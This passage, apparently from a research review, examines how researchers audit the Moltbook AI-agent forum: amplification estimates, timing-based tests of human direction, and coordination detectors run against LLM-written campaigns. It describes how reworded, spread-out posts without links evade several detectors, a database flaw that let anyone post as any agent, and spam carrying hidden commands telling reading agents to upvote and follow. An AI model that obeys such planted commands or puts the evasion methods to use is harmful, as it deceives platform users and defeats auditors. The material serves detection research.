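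Di Marco and colleagues say that the UK campaign may have been less effective, or that the similarity method may have picked out the wrong accounts. They also caution that their simulation estimates how far a message could spread through the network. It leaves out ranking systems, the content of posts and differences between readers.

### MoltGraph's sixfold difference

In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) tried to measure amplification among agents. Their data cover 11,874 Moltbook agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments from 28 January to 26 February 2026. They also saved 31 snapshots of the forum's feeds, on average ten and a half hours apart, as a rough record of which posts were displayed.

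They define a coordination episode as at least *k* different agents commenting or voting on the same item within a window of Δ minutes, and merge windows that overlap. With *k* = 5 and Δ = 10, they found 5,479 episodes on posts, involving 8.78 agents on average. They then compared posts that had episodes with posts that didn't, from the same submolt and about the same time, and also tried to match them on features such as how active the author was. The difference, which they call lift, is

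100 × (average for coordinated posts − average for comparison posts) / average for comparison posts.

The coordinated posts got 506% more engagement in the first five days, or about six times as much, and 243% more exposure in the feed snapshots. Mukherjee and colleagues present these differences as associations and don't claim that coordination caused them.

Much of the difference in engagement could come from how coordination is defined. A post needs a burst of interactions to count as coordinated, and if the burst comes in the first five days, those same interactions count as engagement. The average post in the data has about 1.77 comments. If the comparison posts had that many, and each coordinated post had only one comment from each agent in its episode (8.78 agents on average), the lift would be about 400% without any response from outside the episode. The definition's actual contribution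 is uncertain because the engagement measure includes votes as well as comments.

Popularity can also cause bursts of comments. The most discussed post in the data, a warning about the security of files that agents install, drew 2,489 comments from 895 agents. A post that receives 30 comments an hour will average five every ten minutes, even if no agents have coordinated. Price and colleagues found that accounts that joined Moltbook early gathered a disproportionate share of attention. A well-known agent's posts would attract both early bursts and lasting interest, and matching on authors' activity doesn't correct for their popularity.

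No ground truth shows which bursts were coordinated. Some parts of the paper count a post as coordinated only if it is in a burst and carries Moltbook's spam flag, while others require only the burst. The researchers call the spam-flag labels weak because moderators can miss spam or flag innocent posts.

The episodes also seem to consist almost entirely of comments. The dataset has 158,924 engagement records, nearly equal to the combined number of posts and comments (158,965), which leaves almost no room for individual votes. This fits the difficulty Price's team had finding out who voted. If Moltbook ranks posts by votes, a burst of comments isn't direct evidence that anyone pushed a post up the feed.

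The paper reports that 98.33% of episodes lasted less than 24 hours and that the average episode lasted about 4 minutes, but these figures are inconsistent. If the other 1.67% lasted at least 24 hours, the average would be at least 24 minutes. The 98.33% figure also isn't very informative, because a method that looks for ten-minute bursts will mostly find short episodes.

The exposure figure has a similar problem. The paper reports that 87% of coordinated posts appeared in at least one snapshot, and elsewhere counts 5,479 of them. That would mean about 4,780 posts were seen at least once, but the snapshots contain only 3,100 sightings in total. The 243% increase is hard to rely on until this discrepancy is explained.

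In a useful check, Mukherjee and colleagues excluded the activity of 2,328 agents linked to the X account of Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, which they attributed to maintenance and testing. The number of coordinated posts fell from 5,479 to 2,375, the engagement lift fell to 365% and the exposure lift fell to 105%. The remaining lift partly reflects how coordination was defined. The data do show that posts with bursts of comments tended to be popular.

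### Measuring whether coordination mattered

To show that coordination had an effect, an auditor has to identify the group without using the engagement it is supposed to have caused. The auditor could identify the group from its behaviour in one week, then study its effect on different posts the next week. Only engagement from accounts outside the group, after the group has acted, should count. The comparison posts should have had similar ages, votes, feed positions and author followings up to that moment.

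Even careful matching can miss differences in how interesting the posts are. The platform could avoid this problem by running an experiment in which the ranking system ignores a suspected group's votes on a random half of the posts the group votes for. If outsiders read and answer both halves equally often, the votes make no difference.

Measuring reach requires records of what agents read, because a post can rise and fall between two snapshots ten hours apart. Researchers may be able to get better records for agents than for people. Eady and colleagues knew only which tweets could have appeared in someone's feed. If the operator shares an agent's session transcript, it should show which posts the agent fetched.

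Agents also make it easier to test whether amplification causes the equivalent of a change of belief. An operator could start two copies of an agent with the same notes, show them the same post with different numbers of votes and approving replies, and compare what they do over the following days. If only one copy saw the post, any difference could come from the post's content rather than its amplification. The operator would have to repeat the test many times, because the same model can respond differently to the same text.

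## On Moltbook, who was acting: the agents or their operators?

Every account on Moltbook claims to be a machine, so an auditor has to look for the people behind the accounts, whereas Botometer's users looked for machines among accounts that claimed to be people. If an agent posts a manifesto against humanity after weeks of reading other agents' posts, it may have drifted, but if its operator told it that afternoon to write something shocking, the manifesto is evidence about the operator.

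Many cases lie between these two. An operator can leave the agent alone, give it a personality and favourite topics, tell it what to post today, or bypass the model and post text with a script. *When Agents Talk* (2026), from 10a Labs, uses the term "delegated agency" for agents that run on standing instructions. The operator writes files that set the agent's personality, topics and posting rules, and the agent then produces posts that the operator may never read.

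### An open database and 17,000 owners

In Moltbook's first week, the cloud security company Wiz reported that the forum's 1.5 million registered agents had only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each, and that anyone who knew how could post as any of the agents. These findings made many people doubt that the agents were acting on their own.

The code that Moltbook's website sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to its database. Such a key is harmless if the database limits what each visitor can read or change, but Moltbook had set no limits. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that its researchers used the key to read every agent's login token and rewrite a live post. They first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00 the next morning. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same hole, which 404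 Media reported in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*.

People could pose as agents without using the security hole. They could register an account and submit posts with an ordinary web request, and Moltbook had no way to check that a model had written them. Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or a person posing as one.

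In early February, Moltbook began requiring accounts to solve a challenge meant for AI. 10a Labs point out that a person can pass it by hand or with an LLM's help. Real agents can also fail it. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosopher's study of Moltbook's first twelve days, notes that Moltbook briefly suspended an agent called eudaemon_0 for failing the challenge, although it had been posting comments far faster than anyone can type.

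All this shows how easily people could have faked agents, but not how often they did. Wiz goes further and concludes that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio of 88 to 1 can't support that, because it counts registrations, and most registered agents never posted. Anyone could register unlimited agents with a simple loop, and according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), linking an agent to a human operator is optional.

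The ratio looks very different for agents that posted. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), the most detailed attempt to separate human from machine activity on the forum, counted 22,020 agents that posted or commented in the first ten days and identified 18,651 owner accounts on X. That is about 1.2 agents per owner. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because 31% of the owner accounts had no followers and one person may have created several of them.

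### Timing as a fingerprint

Li looked for human direction in the timing of posts. Because OpenClaw's heartbeat timer prompts agents to visit Moltbook, an agent that nobody interferes with should post at fairly even intervals, while a person will prompt it whenever they have the time or an idea. The method has four steps:

1. Take every author with at least five posts. Ignore comments, because an agent may reply as soon as another account mentions it.
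2. List the gaps between successive posts, leaving out any gap under one second as a probable duplicate.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation, or CoV.
4. Classify authors with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and the rest as mixed.

Suppose an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the CoV is 0.18 and the agent counts as autonomous. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the mean is still 4 but the standard deviation is 5.2. The CoV is 1.30, and the agent counts as human-influenced.

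Li collected 226,938 posts over fourteen days. Of the 55,932 authors in the data, 9,838 had posted often enough to be classified. Li classified 15.3% of them as autonomous, 29.9% as mixed and 54.8% as human-influenced.

The 54.8% comes to 5,387 accounts, fewer than one in ten of all authors, although 10a Labs cite it as an estimate that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence. Among the other accounts, timing was unknown for most (82% of all authors) and more regular for the rest.

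The percentages also depend heavily on the dates. An earlier version of the study, which covered ten days and required only three posts, classed 26.5% of authors as autonomous and 36.9% as human-influenced. When Li moved a window through the longer dataset, the autonomous share ranged from 9.2% before a shutdown of the forum to 47.9% after it. New agents were joining throughout, which explains some of the change. Li adds that a longer window reveals more irregularity, so an agent can change class just because the researcher observed it for longer.

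### Why an unattended agent can look human

One long gap is enough to make the method misclassify an agent. An agent might post every four hours until its operator turns the computer off for a long weekend. If it has six gaps of 4 hours and one of 72, the mean is 13.7 hours, the standard deviation is 23.8 hours and the CoV is 1.74. The method would class this agent as human-influenced, although nobody prompted any of its posts.

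In a reply to Li, Lewis lists other ordinary causes of irregular timing. An operator may run out of paid model usage, Moltbook may reject a request and make the agent retry, or another program may wake the agent early. An agent can also visit on schedule and decide not to post.

That last possibility is a serious problem because the heartbeat sets when an agent visits, while Li measured when it posts. Suppose an agent visits at fixed intervals and posts on each visit with probability *p*, regardless of what it did before. The average gap between posts is 1/*p* visits and the standard deviation is √(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the CoV is √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if *p* is above 0.75. The expected CoV is about 0.71 for an agent that posts on half its visits and 0.95 for one that posts on a tenth of them. When agents have few posts, chance will push some of these values above 1.0. So the "autonomous"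 class mostly excludes agents that are selective about when they post.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded how six AI agents, whose identities were known, browsed websites. It found that timing mainly reflected each system's design and could change with the task or the site. ChatGPT's agent had the most variable gaps between requests, probably because it paused to reason or wait for confirmation. These were gaps within a single session, not between posts hours apart, but they show that automated activity can be very uneven.

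Regular timing can also make an operator's posts look autonomous. An operator can write a week of posts in advance and have a script send one every four hours, and Li acknowledges that someone could imitate the heartbeat this way. Li's example of a topic dominated by autonomous authors is a group of 156 posts about "CLAW Mint", 64% of them from authors with regular timing. Price and colleagues describe Moltbook's many token-minting posts as formulaic, so regular timing may be better for identifying simple scripts than LLM agents making their own choices.

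### The shutdown as a test

Li had no list of posts that people were known to have prompted, so the ten-day version relied on agreement between different signals. For example, 28.5% of the most irregular agents had owners with no followers, compared with 18.3% of the most regular agents.

This support largely disappeared in the fourteen-day version, which compared timing with post content and owner type. Both associations had a Cramér's V of 0.04, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Li concluded that the signals measure different things. That may be true, but then neither post content nor owner type confirms that irregular timing indicates a human.

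The main test was therefore the shutdown that followed the discovery of the security hole. Moltbook reset every agent's login before it came back, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li found that 87.7% of the authors who returned early were in the human-influenced class, compared with a baseline of 36.9%, and took this as evidence confirming the method.

The baseline comes from the ten-day version, in which 2,877 of 7,807 authors (36.9%) were human-influenced. The contrast is much smaller against the later version's 54.8%.

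The reset also favoured operators who happened to be at their computers. An agent that returned within hours must have had an attentive operator, but that person might have reconnected it and then left it to run. The test therefore can't show that these operators were choosing what their agents posted.

The shutdown may have produced the irregular timing. Everyone who returned had posted both before and after it, and so had at least one very long gap. Li gives the length as about 44 hours. An agent with one 44-hour gap and *n* gaps of exactly four hours has a CoV of 10√*n* / (*n* + 11), which is above 1.0 for every *n* from 2 to 76, and fourteen days with a 44-hour interruption leave room for only about 73 such gaps. Li's description of the method has no step that removes the gap across the shutdown. Without one, a perfectly regular four-hourly agent that posted on both sides of the shutdown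 would always count as human-influenced. The baseline would be lower because it includes authors who posted only before or only after the shutdown.

The dates are doubtful as well. Li dates the outage from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is about 68 hours, not 44. A return on 2 February would fit the 44 hours, and Li's own data include comments from that day. But the start time is also doubtful, because it is four hours before Wiz first contacted Moltbook, and people found posts made after it. 10a Labs list hundreds from the evening of 31 January, some as late as 20:53, and Lewis quotes others from 1 February. Li notes that the study went from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and that errors may remain.

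Li also compared what agents posted before and after the shutdown. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% to 0.14%, which Li attributed to people having to reconnect before they could prompt more of them. Posts with the phrase "my human" fell from 17.2% to 7.0%, but Li traced the phrase to Moltbook's own instructions and attributed the drop to an interruption in automated suggestions. Promotional posts rose from 20.1% to 28.0%, which Li explained by suggesting that the people behind them were the most eager to return. These changes are weak evidence about who was writing, because human involvement can explain both a fall and a rise, and a similar fall can have another cause.

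### Tracing the viral stories

Moltbook became famous for agents that seemed to become conscious, found a religion and turn against people. Li searched for the first post or comment containing keywords for each of six such stories, and then looked up the timing of its author. The ten-day version gave these results:

| Story | First match (UTC) | Timing of its author |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are conscious | 28 January, 19:25 | Irregular (CoV above 1.0) |
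| Cryptocurrency promotion | 29 January, 00:42 | Very irregular (above 2.0) |
| Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans and moulting | 29 January, 20:40 | Very irregular (above 2.0) |
| Hostility to humans | 30 January, 01:01 | Mixed (0.88) |
| "My human" | Not stated | Too few posts |
| Secret languages between agents | Not stated | Too few posts |

The later version classifies four authors as irregular and one as mixed. It attributes the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's instructions. Li concludes that people were behind most of the viral stories, since none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

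That result would not be surprising even if timing had nothing to do with it. Only 15.3% of the authors Li could classify were autonomous. If five stories had started with authors picked at random from that group, the chance that none was autonomous would be 0.847⁵, or about 44%.

The search may not have found the real origins either. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", which appear in many posts unrelated to AI consciousness. The first match was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought this post was too sophisticated for an AI to write without human help and that the founding post of Crustafarianism had the absurd humour of a human writer, but language models readily write both kinds of text.

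The post about error correction was apparently by an agent called Dominus, since Lewis cites a Dominus post from that time titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". On the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment. No person could have typed that so quickly, so a program was operating the account at least some of the time. An operator could still have suggested the post and then left the agent to comment by itself.

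Li also argues that human influence fades within about two replies, because message length in threads started by human-influenced authors fell from 108 words in the opening post to 19 words two replies down. But length also fell from 113 words to 22 in threads started by autonomous authors, so replies on Moltbook are evidently shorter than posts whoever starts the thread. To find out whether an operator's idea had faded, a researcher would have to follow it through the replies.

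Correctly identifying who started a story would not establish who spread it. If a person invented Crustafarianism and thousands of unattended agents took it up, the person would be responsible for the idea and the agents for its spread. Li found that, on average, 91% of the material on these stories was in new posts and 9% in replies, and inferred that people were broadcasting it. But an agent can also spread a story through new posts, by reading one in its feed and writing another on the same subject.

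### What very fast posting can prove

Very fast posting is stronger evidence of a machine than irregular posting is of a person. Lewis studied agents whose comments came too quickly for a person to have typed them. The agent eudaemon_0 wrote 310 posts and 6,224 comments in eleven days, and 48% of the gaps between its comments were under five seconds. In one case, a 763-character comment appeared less than a millisecond after a 704-character one. Language models don't write that fast either, so the program must have prepared both comments before sending them, or run several copies of the model at once.

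Lewis takes such patterns to rule out human puppeteering. They rule out a person typing each comment into a form, but not a person who tells the program what to write about. Lewis mentions that eudaemon_0's job was to build a security tool for agents, and that it posted mostly about trust and security between agents. Its operator may have told it to promote that subject, or it may have written about what was already in its notes, and the timestamps would look the same in both cases.

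Lewis also points out that agents were describing Moltbook accurately when the forum was only days old, too new for any model to have learned about it in training. The information must have reached them while they were running. It could have come from Moltbook's files or other agents' posts, but it could equally have come from an operator's message.

Some accounts were plainly automated and directed by people. 10a Labs describe two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, that produced 7,179 spam posts on 31 January, including 4,999 in one minute. Some of the spam contained hidden instructions, disguised as system commands, for any agent that read it to upvote and follow. A script sent the posts, but a person presumably decided what they were for.

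Li found something similar in the comments. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 comments, nearly all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes all four accounts to one operator, which is plausible, but separate people running the same script on the newest posts could also produce short gaps.

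These four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li collected in the first ten days, but their share of all comments is unknown and probably different. Li had 405,707 comments from that period, whereas *Form Without Function* reports a peak of 2.2 million in a single day between 4 and 6 February, so Li's collection missed most of the comments.

### How other researchers handle the uncertainty

Many researchers have decided not to say who was acting. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days of Moltbook, warns that it could not tell whether a given agent was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. Price and colleagues avoid claims about where posts came from. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) limits its findings to text that looks agent-like, although the busiest poster in its data averaged a post every three and a half minutes for 15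 days, which suggests substantial automation.

10a Labs looked for Moltbook posts that try to steal passwords or make agents run harmful commands. Such a post is dangerous to an agent that obeys it, whether it came from a person or another agent, so 10a Labs didn't need to know who wrote it.

By contrast, Lingyao Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, present their analysis of 122,438 posts as a description of how autonomous agents communicate. They state that only verified AI agents could post, but their data run to 4 February and so include the days when anyone could post as any agent. Their topic counts may well be accurate, but they can't show that agents chose those topics.

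### Better evidence

A better timing measure would limit the influence of any single long gap. In the long-weekend example, six of the seven gaps are exactly four hours, so the median gap and the share of gaps close to it would both reveal the schedule. An auditor could also check whether posts tend to fall at the same minutes past the hour, even when the agent skips some visits. These measures would still show only that a timer started the agent's turn.

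Writing style might help show when an operator takes over an agent's account. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports that a classifier identified the account that wrote a text 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% of the time on Reddit. If an agent's style suddenly changed for a few posts, its operator might have written them. But the operator might also have switched to another model, and an operator who prompted the agent to "post about our new coin" could change the subject without changing the style.

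Moltbook's logs would be more useful than either. They could show when an agent visited without posting, which would distinguish an agent that visits irregularly from one that posts selectively. The operator's session transcript would be better still, because it could show whether a scheduled heartbeat or a message from the operator came just before a post. To assess delegated agency, the auditor would also need the agent's standing instructions and the dates when the operator changed them.

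An experiment could measure how often the timing method is wrong. Researchers could run several hundred agents on a copy of the forum, leave some unattended, prompt others at random times, and have scripts post for the rest. They could also shut down some of the computers overnight and reset every login halfway through. Because they would know the source of every post, they could count how many unattended agents scored above 1.0 and how many scripted ones scored below 0.5.

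## Do coordination detectors still work when LLMs write the messages?

An auditor can know that agents wrote a set of posts without knowing whether those agents are working together. The methods that exposed coordinated accounts on Twitter assume that authentic users act independently, so they treat surprising similarity as suspicious. LLMs make similarity a less reliable sign of coordination. An operator can have a model reword a message for every account, so a campaign never has to repeat the same text. Unconnected agents may also behave alike because they share a model, a file of instructions or a timer.

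### Campaigns planted among real channels

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested five detectors on campaigns they had created themselves, so they knew who the members were. Their data came from Telegram, a messaging app where public channels broadcast to subscribers and forward each other's posts. They collected 1.07 million messages, mostly in English and Russian, from 195 channels. The messages date from March to August 2025, and about a fifth are about the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran.

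They then added fake channels to the data, but not to Telegram itself. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. For each fake channel, an LLM imitated a different real channel and wrote ten ordinary posts a day about the news, plus one or four that pushed the campaign's message, such as a claim that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys. The researchers varied the wording, the timing and whether the posts had a link. They generated each of 20 combinations three times.

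The detectors look for different kinds of match between two channels:

- **Identical text:** the same words within an hour.
- **Shared links:** the same link within an hour.
- **Synchrony:** posts in the same two-minute slots more often than the channels' activity would predict.
- **Similar wording:** many of the same words and word pairs within six hours.
- **Similar meaning:** posts within six hours of each other that have similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and the one used here gives a sentence and its translation similar numbers.

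The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen campaign channel scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each campaign had ten channels, which each pushed the message four times a day unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
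| Copied, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Half English and half Russian, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours, during the June war | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
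| Vague claim, reworded, once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague claim in each channel's own voice, once a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

An operator can easily defeat the first three detectors by rewording the message, spreading out the posts and leaving out the link. The detector for similar wording holds up better, partly because reworded posts still repeat distinctive names, but its score dropped to 0.63 for a campaign of five channels. The detector for similar meaning found every campaign that posted four times a day.

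The scores for the quiet campaigns were fairly high, at 0.94 and 0.87, but typically at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. The scoring method helps explain why. For each pair of channels, the detector divides the number of matches by √(*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ), where *n*ᵢ and *n*ⱼ are the numbers of original posts by each channel. A channel's suspicion score is the sum of its five highest results.

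Suppose each campaign post matches one post from every other campaign channel, and nothing else matches. A channel with four campaign posts among its 14 daily posts scores 5 × 4/14, or about 1.4. A channel with one among 11 scores 5 × 1/11, or about 0.45. In the first week of July, the median score among a large group of the real channels was 0.14, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44. A campaign that posts rarely is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary channels that repeat each other a lot.

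The detector had to flag 16.6% of the real channels to catch 80% of the channels in the quiet campaign where each channel used its own voice. That is about 32 false flags for 8 correct ones. The false flags fell unevenly across political perspectives. The detector flagged 30% of the real channels labelled "alternative geopolitics", 29% of those that compile open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. For campaigns that posted four times a day, it never flagged more than 0.3% of real channels.

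The similar-wording detector had a different bias. During the June war, it flagged five of eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. Both detectors tend to flag communities whose members relay the same sources, so an auditor should check the errors for each community separately.

The perfect scores may somewhat overstate how well the detector works. One model wrote all the campaign channels' ordinary posts from the same day's headlines, so those posts may also have matched each other. Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that these posts may be less varied than real ones. One could test for this by adding LLM-written channels that have no campaign to promote and counting how many the detector flags.

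### Why every detector failed in the simulation

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which one model, Qwen2.5-72B, played 100 of the channels. For each channel, they gave the model a description, sample posts and a typical posting rate taken from the real channel. The news came from the real posts of 20 state-affiliated channels. In each simulated hour, the model read up to 12 recent messages for a channel and decided what to post or forward.

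The simulation was realistic in some ways. Its daily number of posts about the conflict correlated with the real number at 0.86. On the first day of the June war, these posts rose to 2.2 times their usual level, although nobody had told the model to react. But posts in the real channels rose to 10.6 times their usual level.

When the researchers ran a reworded campaign inside the simulation, the similar-meaning detector scored only 0.61 and 0.58 in two runs, and the other detectors did little better or worse than chance. Across all the simulated campaigns, catching 80% of the campaign channels also meant flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

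One reason is that the campaign channels published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten. By the same calculation as before, four matching posts among 49.5 give a score of about 0.40, as low as in a quiet campaign. The bigger problem was that ordinary channels scored much higher in the simulation than in reality. Their median score rose from 0.14 to 6.1, which made them more than 40 times as uniform in meaning. Even without the extra posts, a score of 1.4 would have been far too low to stand out.

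The simulated channels were so alike because the same model generated all their responses to the same news. In a three-month run, 52% of their messages were about the conflict, compared with 27% of the real channels' messages. They also ended up forwarding the same posts. The campaign tests used a version that partly corrected the excessive focus on the conflict.

Moltbook's agents run on various models and have many operators, so they may be less uniform than this. An auditor should measure how alike the forum's ordinary agents are before trusting a detector that worked on human writing.

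Agents can also pick up a campaign's message by reading it. In some runs, the researchers let ordinary simulated channels see the campaign's posts. In each of the two runs with a reworded campaign, 15 of these channels restated its message in their own posts, while none did when the campaign was isolated. The detector flagged 11 of the 15, compared with about half of the other ordinary channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that channels influenced by a campaign are among the most likely to be mistaken for its members. The evidence is weak because it comes from 15 channels and a nearly useless detector, but the risk is plausible because both groups would be making the same claims.

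### Why unconnected agents sound alike

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 language models on open-ended questions and found that different models' answers overlapped heavily in meaning and sometimes shared whole phrases. It treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign that answers had converged, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which naturally have little in common. They instead looked at pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Answers in the original study passed that mark two or three times as often, so some extra similarity remained, but much of the similarity came from answering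 the same question.

Even a shared idea can be weak evidence of contact. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Two answers picked at random would have about a 65% chance of both making that comparison. Two agents that independently read a post about time could easily both make it too.

Models also have recognisable vocabularies. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) simulated forums whose agents had personas taken from real Moltbook accounts and ran on up to four models from a set of five. The agents' word choice was enough to identify the model with 92% accuracy and the persona with 33% accuracy, still 14 times better than chance.

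The choice of model also affected who talked to whom. Agents running on gpt-oss-20b commented on each other's posts 44% more than they would have under random mixing. Agents on the other four models also favoured these posts, so the pattern need not reflect any agreement among the gpt-oss-20b agents, but an auditor might mistake them for a ring of accounts promoting one another.

An agent's instructions can affect its messages as much as its model does. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. Average message length ranged from 9 to 261 words when they changed only the file that describes an agent's personality, and from 92 to 216 when they changed only the model. The personalities were deliberately extreme and each version had just one agent, so this doesn't establish which matters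 more in general.

All 13 agents ran on one server, followed the same checklist file and woke on a schedule about 400 times that week. A detector for shared control would be right to flag them, but they had no joint plan.

An outsider usually can't check whether two agents have the same instructions, because even Moltbook can't access the files that contain them, according to *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026). But many agents may share text that their operators didn't write. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) found that OpenClaw's template for the personality file includes principles such as "have opinions" and "earn trust through competence", so agents whose operators leave the template unchanged will have the same principles.

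### Ten agents with the same goal

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the similarity among a campaign's members depends on their working together. The study simulated a Twitter-like network of 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, and half of them were sympathetic to the campaign.

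The researchers ran the simulation three times under each of three conditions. In the first, the ten campaign agents had the same goal but no information about each other. In the second, they had a list of their teammates. In the third, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and received a joint strategy based on their suggestions.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates listed | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
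|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of what they reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of reshares that went to campaign agents' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that giving agents a list of their teammates produced nearly as much coordination as joint planning, without any guidance on how to coordinate. But according to their appendix, the prompt containing the list also explicitly told the agents to coordinate, so the list may not explain all of the coordination.

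The "goal only" column is more informative for an auditor. Those agents' posts scored 0.27 higher on similarity than ordinary agents' posts, and joint planning added only another 0.02. Similar posts could therefore help an auditor find this campaign, but could hardly show whether its members were in contact. The similarity of their reshares was somewhat more revealing, because planning raised it from 0.28 to 0.35.

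The ordinary agents are also a poor comparison group, because they had individual profiles and opposing politics while the campaign agents had nearly identical prompts. The experiment didn't include a group of ten agents with the same harmless prompt, such as one to recommend good recipes, and those agents might have been as similar to each other as the campaign agents were.

### Four signals on Moltbook

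*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) looked for agents under shared control on Moltbook. It searched nine days of posts and comments, up to 5 February 2026, for four signals and found at least one in 3,734 of 27,270 agents (13.7%).

| Signal | What they found | A possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different accounts post the same text | 4,300 repeated posts, with 20,211 copies in total | A shared template, or a command with a fixed format |
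| Two accounts are active in mostly the same ten-minute windows | 160 pairs | Timers that happen to coincide |
| Names differ only by a number | 301 groups | A popular name that was already taken |
| An account comments on its own posts | 1,183 agents | An instruction to follow up on one's posts |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that nearly one in seven agents was part of a coordinated campaign. The evidence doesn't support such a strong claim, because they counted any agent that showed a single signal and had no null model to show how often each signal would appear by chance. One of the signals was an account replying to itself, which isn't evidence of a relationship with other accounts. Leaving out agents with only that signal could reduce the total to as few as 2,551, or 9.4%.

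A shared template could easily produce the first signal. Zhang and colleagues found that 51.2% of all comments were exact copies of templates, though some of these were one agent repeating itself. In the largest operation they identified, 136 accounts posted, 2,411 times in total, a command to create a cryptocurrency called CLAW. One person may have run many of these accounts, but separate owners who wanted the coin would presumably have had to post the same command.

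A shared timer could produce the second signal. Suppose two agents visit at the same times and each independently posts on a proportion *p* of its visits. Of the windows in which at least one agent posts, both are expected to post in a share of about *p* / (2 − *p*). This share is above 0.5, the cutoff Zhang and colleagues used, if *p* is above two-thirds. Their most closely matched pair, VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, overlapped in 61 of 64 windows. Two unrelated agents on the same schedule would overlap that much if each posted on about 98% of its visits.

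Such a coincidence is plausible. An agent that visits exactly every four hours uses one ten-minute window in every 24. If two agents follow that schedule from random start times, they have a 1 in 24 chance of always sharing a window. MoltGraph's ten-minute bursts have the same weakness.

Names can be better evidence that accounts share an operator. One group consisted of 141 accounts called "coalition_node_" followed by a number, and a popular name seems unlikely to explain that. They almost certainly had one operator, but an operator who wanted to hide this would have chosen less obvious names.

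Combining signals helps only if they don't have the same innocent cause. Twenty agents showed at least three of the signals, so they deserve a closer look. But if two operators install the same package of instructions, it could give their agents the same text and schedule. An auditor who treated these as two independent pieces of evidence would be too confident.

### A fairer comparison

An auditor needs to know how similar two uncoordinated agents would be if they had the same model, instructions and reading material. Silva and colleagues already compare a pair of Twitter accounts with random accounts that are equally active. For LLM agents, the comparison pairs should also match on model, instructions and reading material, but have different operators and no known contact.

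In an invented example, agents A and B write similar posts, and so do agents C and D. All four run on the same model, use OpenClaw's default files and read the same submolt. The auditor compares each pair with 999 pairs of people who write about the same topic, and then with 999 matched pairs of agents.

| Comparison group | Pairs at least as similar as A and B | Pairs at least as similar as C and D |
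|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 0 |
| Matched agents | 310 | 4 |

By the formula Silva and colleagues use, both pairs look suspicious compared with people (*p* = 0.002 and 0.001). Compared with matched agents, only C and D still stand out (*p* = 0.005), and A and B look ordinary (*p* = 0.311).

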